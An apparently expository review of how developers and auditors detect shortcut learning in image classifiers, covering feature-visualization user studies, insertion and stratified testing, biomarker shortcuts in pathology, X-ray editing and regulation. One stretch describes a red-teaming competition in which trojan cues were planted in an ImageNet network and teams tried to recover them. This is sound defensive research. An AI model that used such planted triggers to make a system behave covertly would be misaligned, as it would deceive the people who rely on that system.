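Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether synthetic images or photographs better help people predict what activates a channel in InceptionV1. They made the synthetic images with the method of Olah and colleagues. In the main comparison, participants saw nine images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it least, either all synthetic or all photographs, and then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. Photographs helped them much more than synthetic images did, and they answered almost four seconds faster with photographs. Specialists in neural networks did no better than other participants.

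The new photographs came from the same extremes as the real reference images, which might seem to favour those reference images. Borowski and colleagues answer that an explanation is meant to predict what a network does with real images. That is a fair answer for a biopsy model, which will only ever see real slides. But participants can do the task without knowing what the channel responds to. If a channel responds to grass and its top photographs all show cows in fields, a participant can match one cow to another and be right every time.

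A second experiment, reported in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021), tested whether people could work out which part of a photograph mattered to a channel. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates the channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different area. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. The researchers recruited 323 people online, with 50 in each condition of the main comparison, and two of the researchers also took the test.

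| Experiment | Participants | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs | Correct with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 10 | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment | 23 | 72% | 91% | Not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered patches | 50 per condition | 67% | 67% | 60% |

Guessing would score 50% in every case. On the covered patches, the difference between synthetic images and photographs has a margin of error of about five points, so one of them could still have a small advantage. People shown a mixture of the two also scored 67%. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible, without looking at any reference images, would have scored 63%.

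Synthetic images showed no advantage in the second task, with covered patches. That task should have favoured them if, as Olah and colleagues had argued, synthesis separates the cause of a response from things that merely accompany it. But photographs also lost the large lead they had in the first task. Looking for a shortcut is closer to the second task, because it requires knowing whether a model responds to the mark or to the cells beside it.

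*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) later repeated the first task with nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. Photographs again helped more than synthetic images for every network compared, and people given photographs answered about 80% of questions correctly. Synthetic images worked better for a robust ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one, which supports Singla and Feizi's choice of network, but photographs still worked much better than synthetic images from either. The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks by testing people on photographs that produced slightly less extreme responses, at the 99th percentile instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs and came close to guessing when they were synthetic, so even real examples mostly teach people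 about a unit's most extreme responses.

All three studies tested single channels or units rather than whole classes, and used methods close to that of Olah and colleagues, so they don't show how well people would do with Tagade and Rumbelow's images. Newer synthetic images are clearer. In part of their user study for VITAL, Görgün and colleagues asked people how well a synthetic image for a unit matched the real image patches that most activate that unit, and VITAL scored better than an earlier method. But if the aim is to resemble those patches, a developer who has them could show them instead.

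### What a collection of images can't show

Defenders of synthesis reply that an outside auditor often has no training images, because of privacy rules or because a company refuses to share its data. The auditor could search slides from elsewhere, but if none has the hospital's mark, the top images for a unit that responds to the mark will show only other features that activate it weakly. The auditor may then draw the wrong conclusion about what the unit does. A synthetic image could still show the mark, since synthesis isn't limited to an existing collection.

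A second objection is that real images contain many things at once. Suppose again that the laboratory marks 95% of tumour slides, and that a unit responds only to cell shape. The chance that its top five tumour slides all have marks is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so a viewer could easily conclude that the unit detects marks. A heatmap would help if the mark were in a corner, but not if the cue were the stain colour across the whole slide.

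The lowest-ranked slides are more informative, as Wang and colleagues found with their photographs. Suppose 25 of 500 tumour slides have no mark. If a unit responds to the mark, those 25 will be at the bottom of its ranking. If it responds to cell shape, and the marks are unrelated to cell shape, the chance that the bottom five are all unmarked is about 2 in 10 million. Anyone who compares the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked slides can tell these units apart, provided they notice the mark.

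Real images are the better starting point for a developer who has the training data, if it includes some exceptions to the shortcut. They are easy to inspect, people understand them better than synthetic images, and nobody has to wonder whether a generator added the suspicious feature. The case for synthesis is stronger when the auditor has only the model. Synthesis can also help developers who have all the data if, for example, a laboratory marked every tumour slide and no benign one. They then have to create an image with only the mark or only the tumour, by synthesis or by editing a real slide.

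## The case for tests that separate the cue from the diagnosis

If a developer adds a laboratory mark to a real benign slide and the model changes its answer to "tumour", the mark caused the change, because nothing else is different. Some researchers think only evidence of this kind can establish that a model relies on a cue. A synthetic image, a heatmap or a row of high-scoring photographs can suggest that it does, but someone then has to check the model's predictions on images in which the cue appears without the diagnosis, or the diagnosis without the cue.

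Images that show the cue without the diagnosis, or the diagnosis without the cue, are rare in an ordinary test set. A developer can create them by adding the cue to images that lack it, pick out the few real ones, or use images from another hospital, where the cue may not accompany the diagnosis.

### The insertion test

The *insertion test* starts with images that lack the suspected cue and that the model does not assign to the suspected class. The developer adds the cue to each one and runs the model again:

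insertion score = images now assigned to the suspected class / images tested

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) defined this score in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* and used it to sort their experimental models. They counted a model as reliant on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

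Suppose a developer takes 400 unmarked benign slides that a tumour classifier classifies correctly. Pasting the laboratory's mark into a corner changes 312 of the answers to "tumour", so the insertion score is 312/400, or 0.78, with a margin of error of about 0.04. The developer then repeats the test with a neutral mark of the same size and in the same position, but with a shape and colour that the laboratory never uses. This changes 12 answers, a score of 0.03, so covering a little tissue or adding any odd object explains very little of the 0.78. Without the neutral mark, the developer couldn't have ruled out that the model classifies anything unusual as a tumour, which would be a different fault and need a different repair.

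The two cut-offs served to pick clear cases for an experiment and aren't safety limits. A score of 0.78 falls between them, but a model shouldn't be deployed if a pen mark can make it misclassify three out of four benign slides.

The insertion test also works on the model for which even a perfect search failed, whose response to the mark stops growing at a strength of 0.2. On real slides, that model's output is at most 0.3 without a mark and at least 0.6 with one. If the model answers "tumour" when its output is above 0.5, adding a mark changes every benign answer to "tumour" and the insertion score is 1. The test uses marks of ordinary strength on ordinary slides, so the model's response to extreme inputs doesn't affect the result.

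However, the insertion score counts only changed answers, so a model can score low and still use the cue. On four benign slides, for example, the tumour score minus the benign score might be −1, −2, −4 and −6. A mark that adds 3 to this difference changes two of the four answers, while one that adds 0.9 changes none. The insertion score for the second mark is therefore 0, but the mark still multiplies the odds of "tumour" by about 2.5 and could decide a borderline case. Developers can detect such effects by also recording how far the class scores move.

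Adding marks to benign slides also measures only false alarms. In a cancer clinic, the worse error is usually a missed tumour, which can happen when a model treats the absence of a mark as a sign that the tissue is benign. To measure this, the developer has to erase the marks from tumour slides and count how many tumours the model then misses. Erasing marks is harder than adding them because something has to fill the space where the mark was.

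A pasted mark may also look different from real ink. The study of surgical skin markings avoided this problem by using photographs of the same lesions with and without real ink. Its results imply that the ink changed the answer for at least 45% of the harmless moles that the model had classified correctly without ink, which is an insertion score of at least 0.45.

### Cues that nobody can paste in

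Developers can't cut some cues, such as a patient's age or the general look of an aggressive tumour, out of one slide and paste them into another. *Stratified testing* uses real cases instead. The developer groups the test images by the suspected cue and measures performance within each group. The cue is the same for every image in a group, so it can't help the model distinguish between them. Zech and colleagues did this when they scored their pneumonia detector separately on each hospital's X-rays.

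Measuring a model's accuracy separately within each tumour grade (a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks) can fail to reveal a shortcut. Suppose half of 1,000 tumours are high-grade and half are low-grade, and 80% of the high-grade tumours and 20% of the low-grade ones have some mutation. A model that is supposed to detect the mutation but detects only the grade predicts the mutation for every high-grade tumour and for no low-grade ones. It is right 80% of the time both overall and within each grade, so stratified accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. AUC, which measures how well the model ranks tumours with the mutation above those without it, does. It is 0.80 for the whole collection but 0.5, the level of chance, within each grade, because the model gives all tumours of the same grade the same score.

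Stratified testing also needs enough exceptions to the pattern. If a test set contains only 25 unmarked tumour slides and the model detects 15 of them, its detection rate is 60%, give or take about 19 points.

A model can also perform worse within groups without having learned a shortcut. If the mutation itself makes tissue look more abnormal, a high grade is partly an effect of the mutation and a legitimate sign for the model to use. Comparing only tumours of the same grade removes that sign. Someone who knows the biology has to judge whether the model should have been using grade.

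*External validation* means testing the model on images from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Unlike the other two tests, it doesn't require anyone to identify a possible cue beforehand, because any cue that predicts the diagnosis only at the original hospitals won't help the model at the new ones.

A poor result on outside cases doesn't identify its cause. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes mutation classifiers that did worse on cases from outside their training collection. It also lists many things that can differ between collections, including the stain, the scanner, the magnification, the thickness of the tissue section and the mix of patients. A model could do worse under a different stain simply because the cells are harder to make out, with no shortcut involved. Some models in the review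 had no outside test because their developers had trained and tested them at a single centre.

External validation also misses shortcuts that work everywhere. These may be common in cancer because the disease itself causes some of them.

### Shortcuts made of real tissue

Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues at the University of Warwick looked for such shortcuts in a 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. They examined models that use routine stained slides to predict *biomarkers*, molecular traits such as gene mutations that help doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories normally identify biomarkers with molecular tests, so a model that needed only the slide would be quicker and cheaper. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

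The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* gives the example of mutations in BRAF, a gene associated with cancer. These mutations often occur with microsatellite instability (MSI), in which errors build up in short, repetitive stretches of DNA. A model can learn to predict BRAF mutations by recognising MSI. Its predictions are good when the two occur together but unreliable when a tumour has only one. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* adds that the two biomarkers point to different treatments, so a patient could get the wrong treatment.

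The researchers combined stratified testing with permutation testing, which compares a result with what random reshuffling would produce. Accuracy fell substantially when they tested models on only high-grade breast cancers or only tumours with MSI. Models that predict MSI in colorectal cancer also did worse within groups of tumours that shared other, related molecular features. Performance also fell when they grouped patients by grade or by the number of mutations in the tumour.

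They also compared the models with predictions from tumour grade alone. On some tasks, the models reached accuracy scores of just over 80%, while grade alone reached about 75%. Pathologists already record the grade, so a hospital would gain little from such a model. The similar scores alone don't prove that the models were using grade, because two predictors with similar accuracy can rely on different information. The drops in performance among tumours of the same grade are stronger evidence, because they show how much performance is lost when grade can't help.

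A doctor who orders a BRAF result needs it to be right even when the patient's tumour has MSI and no BRAF mutation. A mutation may partly cause the features that go with it, which would make them legitimate signs for the models to use, but relying on them could still give this patient the wrong result.

These shortcuts are a serious problem for anyone who hopes to verify a model by inspecting synthetic class images. Suppose a BRAF model has learned to detect MSI instead, and a program synthesises the image that the model scores highest. Even if the method works perfectly, the image will show tissue typical of MSI, with no pen mark or metal token. A pathologist who knows that tumours with BRAF mutations often look like that could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model has learned to detect the mutation itself.

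The BRAF model needs testing on tumours that have a BRAF mutation or MSI but not both. A developer could also synthesise one image for this model and another for a model that predicts MSI, and ask pathologists to tell them apart. That might help a little, but it can't replace the test, because images that look different don't show that the BRAF model can separate the two traits on real slides.

### Editing X-rays to create the missing cases

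Image generators can now add some diseases to a chest X-ray, although nobody can add MSI to a slide. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combines two existing models into an editor for this purpose. The user supplies a real X-ray and a short prompt, such as "edema" for fluid in the lungs. The program adds a limited amount of noise to the X-ray, and a diffusion model trained on chest X-rays removes the noise while following the prompt. Adding less noise preserves more of the patient's anatomy. An edit takes under two seconds on a consumer graphics card.

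To check the edits, Cooke and colleagues took X-rays of 100 patients with no recorded abnormality and used the program to add each of eight findings to every X-ray. Two readers split the 800 edited images between them and assessed them without seeing the prompts. They judged 745 (93%) to be realistic. For six of the findings, the requested abnormality appeared in 89% (pneumonia) to 99% (hernia and lung mass) of the images. The other two, emphysema and lung nodules, appeared in only 76% and 70%, so the researchers dropped them. They acknowledge that the readers saw no unedited X-rays for comparison, which may have made the realism figure too high.

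They then tested four publicly available models that each detect many conditions, comparing each model's predictions for a normal X-ray before and after adding one finding. A model that recognises each condition by its own signs should raise its score for the added finding and leave unrelated scores mostly unchanged. In all four models, adding one finding shifted the predictions for the others. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points, measured against its predictions for the whole collection. The models seem partly to be detecting that a patient is ill and raising every score in response.

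This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the pasted laboratory mark, because the editor often changes more than the prompt asks for. When the prompt was for fluid in the lungs, the readers also found an enlarged heart in 92% of the images. Heart failure commonly causes both, but a model that raises its score for an enlarged heart in those images is correct. With the other prompts, an enlarged heart appeared in 35 to 50% of the images. Cooke and colleagues report median changes, and at least half of those images had no enlarged heart, so correct detection alone is unlikely to explain a large median shift.

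Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the editor may also leave traces too faint for a radiologist to see. Such traces could shift a model's predictions for every condition, whatever the prompt. The equivalent of the neutral mark would be to run the same X-rays through the editor with a prompt for a normal chest and subtract any shift that causes. The study instead compared the edited X-rays with untouched originals.

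Cooke and colleagues also trained a model on real X-rays from the NIH together with 136,000 synthetic ones, and compared it with an existing model that had learned from real NIH X-rays only. PadChest, a collection from a hospital in Alicante, served as an external test for both. The figures are AUCs:

| Finding | NIH, real images only | NIH, with synthetic images | PadChest, real images only | PadChest, with synthetic images |
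|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Hernia | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Lung mass | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The new model's predictions for other findings also changed much less when the researchers added one finding. But it had acquired a milder fault in the opposite direction. It tended to miss a second condition when one was already present, because the researchers had requested only one condition in each training edit.

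The improvement at the outside hospital is small for most findings, and removing shortcuts may not be the only reason for it. The diffusion model learned from a large collection of X-rays in Boston, so the synthetic images contained information that the comparison model never had. Ark+, which trained on several collections, beat the new model on five of the six findings at PadChest despite its response to lung masses. A model can therefore have measurable shortcuts and still be the most accurate one available, so a hospital choosing between models would want to know about both accuracy and shortcuts.

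### Where the suspects come from

Defenders of synthetic images can reply that most of these tests require someone to suspect a particular cue first. A developer can't paste in a mark that nobody has thought of, or divide slides by a trait that nobody has recorded. The Warwick researchers tested biomarkers and grades already in the patients' records, and Cooke and colleagues tested conditions that the four models already had labels for. Neither study would have found a pen mark or a change of stain supplier.

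This reply is right about insertion and stratified testing, and it suggests a sensible approach in which developers use synthetic images to find suspected cues and insertion tests to check them. Suppose the synthetic image for "tumour" has a green smear in one corner. The developer can paste a similar smear into a few hundred benign slides and have an insertion score the same day. If the smear scores no higher than a neutral mark, the suspicion was probably wrong, and checking it took little work. Even if four out of five suspected cues were false, the method would be useful, because the insertion test could show which ones were real.

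However, if a synthetic image contains nothing suspicious, the developer has no cue to insert and can't conclude that the model is free of shortcuts.

### What regulators require

Before they can sell most diagnostic software in the United States, manufacturers must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) either that it is substantially equivalent to a product already on the market or that there is reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a non-binding draft, is the most detailed account of how this applies to AI. In October 2026 the agency named finishing the draft as one of its top priorities for the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

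The draft discusses shortcuts directly, calling them confounders or spurious correlations. It warns that a model can learn features peculiar to one scanner or clinical site, and gives the example of melanoma photographs that include a ruler. It also warns that a shortcut is particularly hard to identify if the same confounder is in both the development and validation data, which is the case at the hospital that marks 95% of its tumour slides.

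Its recommendations amount to external validation and stratified testing. Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Manufacturers should also analyse performance by patient group and by relevant conditions, including disease subtype and imaging equipment. A developer who submitted edited X-rays as evidence would have to explain how a program generated them and why they suit the purpose.

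Following these recommendations would expose many laboratory marks and site signatures. It might not expose the BRAF shortcut, because BRAF mutations and MSI tend to occur together at all three sites. To find that shortcut, the manufacturer would have to choose to stratify by MSI. The guidance is also not binding, so a manufacturer may take another approach that meets the legal requirements.

*AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that the European Union's AI Act will impose binding duties on high-risk AI in medical devices and laboratory diagnostics from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* made the change in July 2026. Until the duties start, manufacturers have to comply with the EU's existing rules for medical devices.

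As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to affect health and safety (Article 10), and to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness (Article 15). Both duties are broad enough to cover shortcuts, but neither mentions them or prescribes a test for them. Both articles could also apply only in part to medical products. An amendment reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* allows limits on how Articles 9 to 15 apply where the rules for a type of product already give equal or better protection. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the details.

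## Can people spot a shortcut nobody told them about?

An insertion test can only check a cue that someone already suspects. Supporters and critics disagree about how often synthetic class images lead people to the right cue. Researchers can measure this by planting shortcuts and counting how many people find them.

### Twelve planted cues and eight options

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a large test of this kind in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet with 12 planted cues, each of which made the network predict an unrelated class. For example, a smiley face pasted anywhere in a photograph made it predict "bullfrog", and a fork in the scene could make it predict "cicada".

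| Kind of cue | The four cues | How often the cue produced the planted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the photograph | Smiley face, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole photograph | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Natural object in the scene | Fork, apple, sandwich, doughnut | 31–43% |

The researchers compared nine ways of synthesising pictures. Four used activation maximisation, with two maximising the class score and two maximising the units inside the network that contribute most to that score. The other five searched for something to add to ordinary photographs that would change the network's answer to the chosen class. For each cue, every method produced 100 pictures, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the method's objective. A hundred people then looked at one method's pictures and tried to identify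 each cue from eight options. Another hundred saw the pictures from all nine methods together.

With the best single method, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Some correct answers must have been lucky guesses. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise a cue, they recognised about 42% of the cues. Those who saw all nine methods together did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

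The results for synthetic class images depended heavily on how the program represented the picture. Two versions maximised the same class scores in the same network. One adjusted the strengths of colour waves, as Olah and colleagues had done, and people learned almost nothing from its images. The other drew the picture with a small network that computes the colour at each position, which favours smooth, connected shapes, and it was among the four best methods. An auditor who doesn't already know the shortcut has no obvious way to tell which version to trust. Maximising units inside the network was less effective than maximising the class score, partly because those units often respond to things unrelated to the cue.

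Synthetic class images were also at a disadvantage to the other methods because four of the 12 cues worked only on photographs of one class. A green star, for instance, made the network output "orangutan" only when the photograph showed a wallet. The methods that add something to photographs ran their search on pictures of wallets, but a search that starts from noise has to produce the wallet as well as the star.

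No method helped people find the styles. People did find some of the natural objects, even though the styles produced the planted answer at least twice as often, or nearly so in the weakest case, so a weak effect on the network doesn't explain the failure. If people were guessing about the four styles, an overall score of 49% means they were right about 67% of the time on the other eight cues. The average therefore hides a large difference between cues a person can point to, such as patches, and cues spread over the whole picture, such as styles, which site signatures resemble more closely.

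Casper and colleagues also tested 16 kinds of heatmap on photographs that contained a planted patch. Most were little better at marking the patch than a program that outlines edges. Only one method, which covers parts of the image in turn and records how the output changes, was consistently better. This supports the case for synthesis, because the heatmap methods were given images containing the cue and the synthesis methods were not. However, the two tests measured different things, because the researchers scored heatmaps by how well the marked area matched the patch and did not ask people to identify it.

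A developer's task is harder than the one in the survey. Participants knew from the eight options that there was a cue and what it might look like. A brown ring in a synthetic image could be enough for them to pick "doughnut", whereas someone without the list might see a bird's nest or nothing worth mentioning. Every question also had a cue to find, so the survey can't show how often people would see a shortcut in a model that has none. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted cues very strongly, which may make these cues much easier to find than real faults. However, a developer could also test a guess on the model, while participants could only look at pictures.

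### Naming the cue without a list

A two-part competition in 2023 and 2024, described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), came closer to an open search. In the first part, teams tried to beat the 49% record on the same 12 cues and the same kind of survey. Jieun Yun and colleagues set a new record with an image generator they had tuned to draw patches that change the network's answer. Tagade and Rumbelow's entry came last of the four that qualified, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. The cues that were styles were still hard to identify.

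In the second part, the teams had to name four cues that the organisers had kept secret, by any means they liked. The cues were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, which made the network answer "lawn mower", "drum", "coho salmon" and "punching bag". Five entries submitted these guesses:

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
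| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Moore and colleagues | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Two entries identified all four cues, two identified three, and one identified one. A person is very unlikely to name a carrot as the cue for "drum" by luck, so this is good evidence that researchers can discover a cue they have never seen. They did so even though the cues were weak, producing the planted answer in only 18 to 40% of images. Tagade and Rumbelow found three of the cues without an image generator, and their one wrong answer, a Christmas tree, resembled the real cue in being green and often standing in a pot.

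The competitors still knew more than a developer would. They knew that there were four cues and that each was a natural object. They apparently also knew which classes to examine, since the organisers kept only the cues secret. They were specialists with access to the network, so they could check a guess with an insertion test before submitting it.

Both methods with perfect scores compared the altered network with one that had no planted cues. Angus Nicolson's method, which produces words instead of pictures, ranks concepts by how much more the altered network responds to them than an ordinary ImageNet network does. Yun and colleagues looked for differences between the two networks' predictions. Such a comparison makes a planted cue much easier to find, but a developer with a biopsy model has no clean version to compare it with. Any other model trained on that hospital's slides would probably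 have learned the mark too. Tagade and Rumbelow describe no such comparison, so their score of three out of four may be a better guide to what a developer could achieve.

### Strong features hide weak ones

Tagade and Rumbelow changed their 2023 method for the competition because, when they maximised the class score, the strongest natural features of the class tended to hide weaker ones, including the planted cues. For example, the image for "cicada" could fill with wings and leave no room for a fork.

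They therefore replaced the class score with a cosine similarity, which depends on the direction of a list of numbers and not on its size. They do not give the formula, but a plausible version compares the responses of the network's last units with the weights that connect those units to the class:

cosine similarity = (weights · responses) / (length of weights × length of responses)

The top line is the class score, apart from a constant. Suppose the score for "cicada" depends on a wing unit with a weight of 3 and a fork unit with a weight of 1. Suppose the picture can produce a total response of 10, which the search can divide between the two units.

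| What the picture contains | Class score | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Wings 10, fork 0 | 30 | 0.95 |
| Wings 7.5, fork 2.5 | 25 | 1.00 |

A search for the highest class score produces an image of only wings, because wings add three times as much to the score as fork would in the same space. A search for the highest cosine similarity produces an image of both, in the same proportions as the weights.

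The example also suggests why the change helped only partly. Leaving out the fork lowers the cosine similarity by just 5%, and if the fork's weight were 0.5 instead of 1, the drop would be 1.4%. A search that stops a little short of the maximum could easily miss a cue like that. Tagade and Rumbelow write that the stronger features still tended to dominate their competition images. They also rewarded differences between images, as Olah and colleagues had done, hoping that some would show the rarer features. They expected that finding planted cues reliably would take larger sets of images and careful tuning, and that this could make the method hard to use at scale.

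Some of the wrong guesses in the competition seem to come from the same problem. Boxing gloves are used with punching bags, and a barrel looks like a drum, so Nguyen's method may have found ordinary features of those classes instead of the planted ones.

This should affect a dominant shortcut less. In the hospital that marks 95% of its tumour slides, the mark may well be the strongest feature and dominate the synthesised image. Secondary cues, such as a slight difference between scanners that adds a little to the tumour score, are the most likely to stay hidden. A developer who finds the mark and removes it from the training slides should synthesise the image again, because a weaker shortcut may then become visible.

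### Reviewers who don't know there is a shortcut

The people in Casper's survey knew that they were looking for a planted cue. Adebayo and colleagues, who devised the insertion score, also studied people who did not know. They trained models to rely on one of three cues: a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and tested three kinds of explanation:

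- Heatmaps.
- Concept scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies through example images, such as floppy ears.
- Rankings of the training images that most influenced the model's answer on a given image.

In the user study, 200 people judged models that identify dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups that a model might rely on a spurious cue. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

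| What participants saw | Not told: normal model | Not told: shortcut model | Told: normal model | Told: shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that, of the explanations tested, only concept scores led people to reject a shortcut model, and only when they knew about the possible cue. The median ratings are slightly more encouraging, because people who hadn't been warned rated the shortcut model a point lower than the normal one when they saw heatmaps or concept scores, and no lower when they saw only predictions. But a rating of 3 is neutral. It wouldn't stop a model from being deployed, and it doesn't show that anyone had worked out what was wrong.

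The warning may have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling the models apart. With concept scores, the group warned about possible cues gave both models a median rating one point lower than the other group, so the gap between the models stayed the same. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

A more basic limitation is that these explanations only describe how the model behaves on the images the reviewer has. Many heatmaps show how much each part of the image contributed to the score. For the model that computes 1·shape + 3·mark, on an unmarked slide with a shape value of 0.3, cell shape contributes 0.3 and the mark contributes 3 × 0 = 0. A model that ignores marks would give the same explanation. Concept scores cover only the concepts someone has supplied, so a reviewer who lists only cell features will learn nothing about the mark. With training-image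 rankings, the reviewer has to start from an image that contains the cue and then notice the same cue in the top-ranked images.

Some heatmaps show the gradient instead, which in this two-number model would be (1, 3) even on an unmarked slide. A real slide has no number labelled "mark", and the gradient in an empty corner is a faint scatter of per-pixel values that few people could recognise as the start of a pen stroke. A synthetic image might reveal the mark because the search follows the gradient for hundreds of steps, and the small changes can build up into something a person recognises.

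Adebayo and colleagues did not test synthetic images, so their negative result doesn't apply directly to such images. Casper and colleagues did test them, but on people who knew there was a cue. Neither study measures whether an unsuspecting reviewer would notice a shortcut in a synthetic class image. The background blur would probably be hard to notice in one, because the smoothness penalty makes every synthetic image somewhat blurred, whether or not the model relies on blur.

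### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations can contain a lot of information about a shortcut even if people can't see it. They replaced the human reviewer with a classifier that predicted whether an explanation came from a model with a shortcut.

The researchers trained models to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 models that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, and the researchers tested it on the other 30 of each, where guessing would be right half the time.

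On one collection of shapes, the classifier judged at least 98% of the heatmaps correctly for every cue. It was as accurate, or nearly so, on unrelated images, which neither contained the cue nor belonged to the class the cue went with. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the heatmaps from these unrelated images that would help a person. On a second, simpler collection, the classifier was right about 72 to 83% of the heatmaps overall, but only 59 to 69% of those from unrelated images.

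Adebayo and colleagues also found a hint of this. They measured how similar the heatmaps of normal and shortcut models were on images without the cue. For hospital tags, three of the four heatmap methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, and by their rule of thumb 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity. So the heatmaps did differ, but two normal models might differ as much from each other, and the study didn't test this. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier avoids this problem because it has to work on models it has never seen.

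The reply corrects the claim that explanations of cue-free images contain no trace of a shortcut, but it doesn't give developers a way to find an unknown one. Its classifier was trained on explanations from 70 models with the same cue. To build one for a biopsy model, a developer would have to train many models that rely on the mark, and so would need to know about the mark first. A classifier trained on squares and stripes would be far more useful if it could also detect reliance on noise. The reply's classifier may also be detecting some side effect of training on altered images rather than the reliance itself.

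Nobody seems to have run the same test on synthetic class images. If a classifier could pick out the shortcut models from their synthetic images but people could not, the images would contain evidence of the shortcut that people fail to see.

### Who reads the pictures

People need some knowledge of a class to see that something in the picture doesn't belong. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), activation maximisation for objects such as screws, knots and lemons produced fingers, hands and arms, much like the arms in Google's dumbbell images. Anyone can tell that a finger is not part of a screw, but features that don't belong are rarely so easy to spot in medical images.

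Models can use cues that no human reader can see. Achara and colleagues describe research in which models could predict a patient's race from several kinds of medical image in which human experts could see no sign of it. In their own earlier work, classifiers that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans used signs of sex and race that people could not interpret by eye. People might not recognise such a cue even in a synthetic image that reproduced it perfectly.

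Recent studies mostly tell human readers what to look for. The people who rated DEXTER's reports knew whether the model had a bias. The instructions for the user study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) explain that the models still learn shortcuts, describe a wolf detector that relies on snow, and ask participants to mark the concepts that focus on the wrong thing. This is a sensible way to repair a model, but it doesn't show whether people would have objected to those concepts without the instructions.

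An AI model could interpret the pictures instead of a person. In 2023, Casper and colleagues gave the eight-option questions to the image-matching model CLIP, which did worse than people. They also used one model to caption sets of image patches that fooled a classifier, then asked ChatGPT what the captions had in common. This worked when the common feature was cats or children, but mostly failed when it was a colour or pattern, such as black and white objects or red cars. For a set of stripes, ChatGPT found no common theme.

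Later systems can run their own experiments. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model that can also read images. Given a class such as "vase", the agent examines high-scoring images, proposes a cue, and generates or edits pictures to test it. When it reaches a conclusion, a second copy of the language model writes prompts for pictures of vases with and without the cue. If the classifier's scores for the two sets are not far enough apart, the agent tries again, for up to ten rounds, though it usually needs only two to four.

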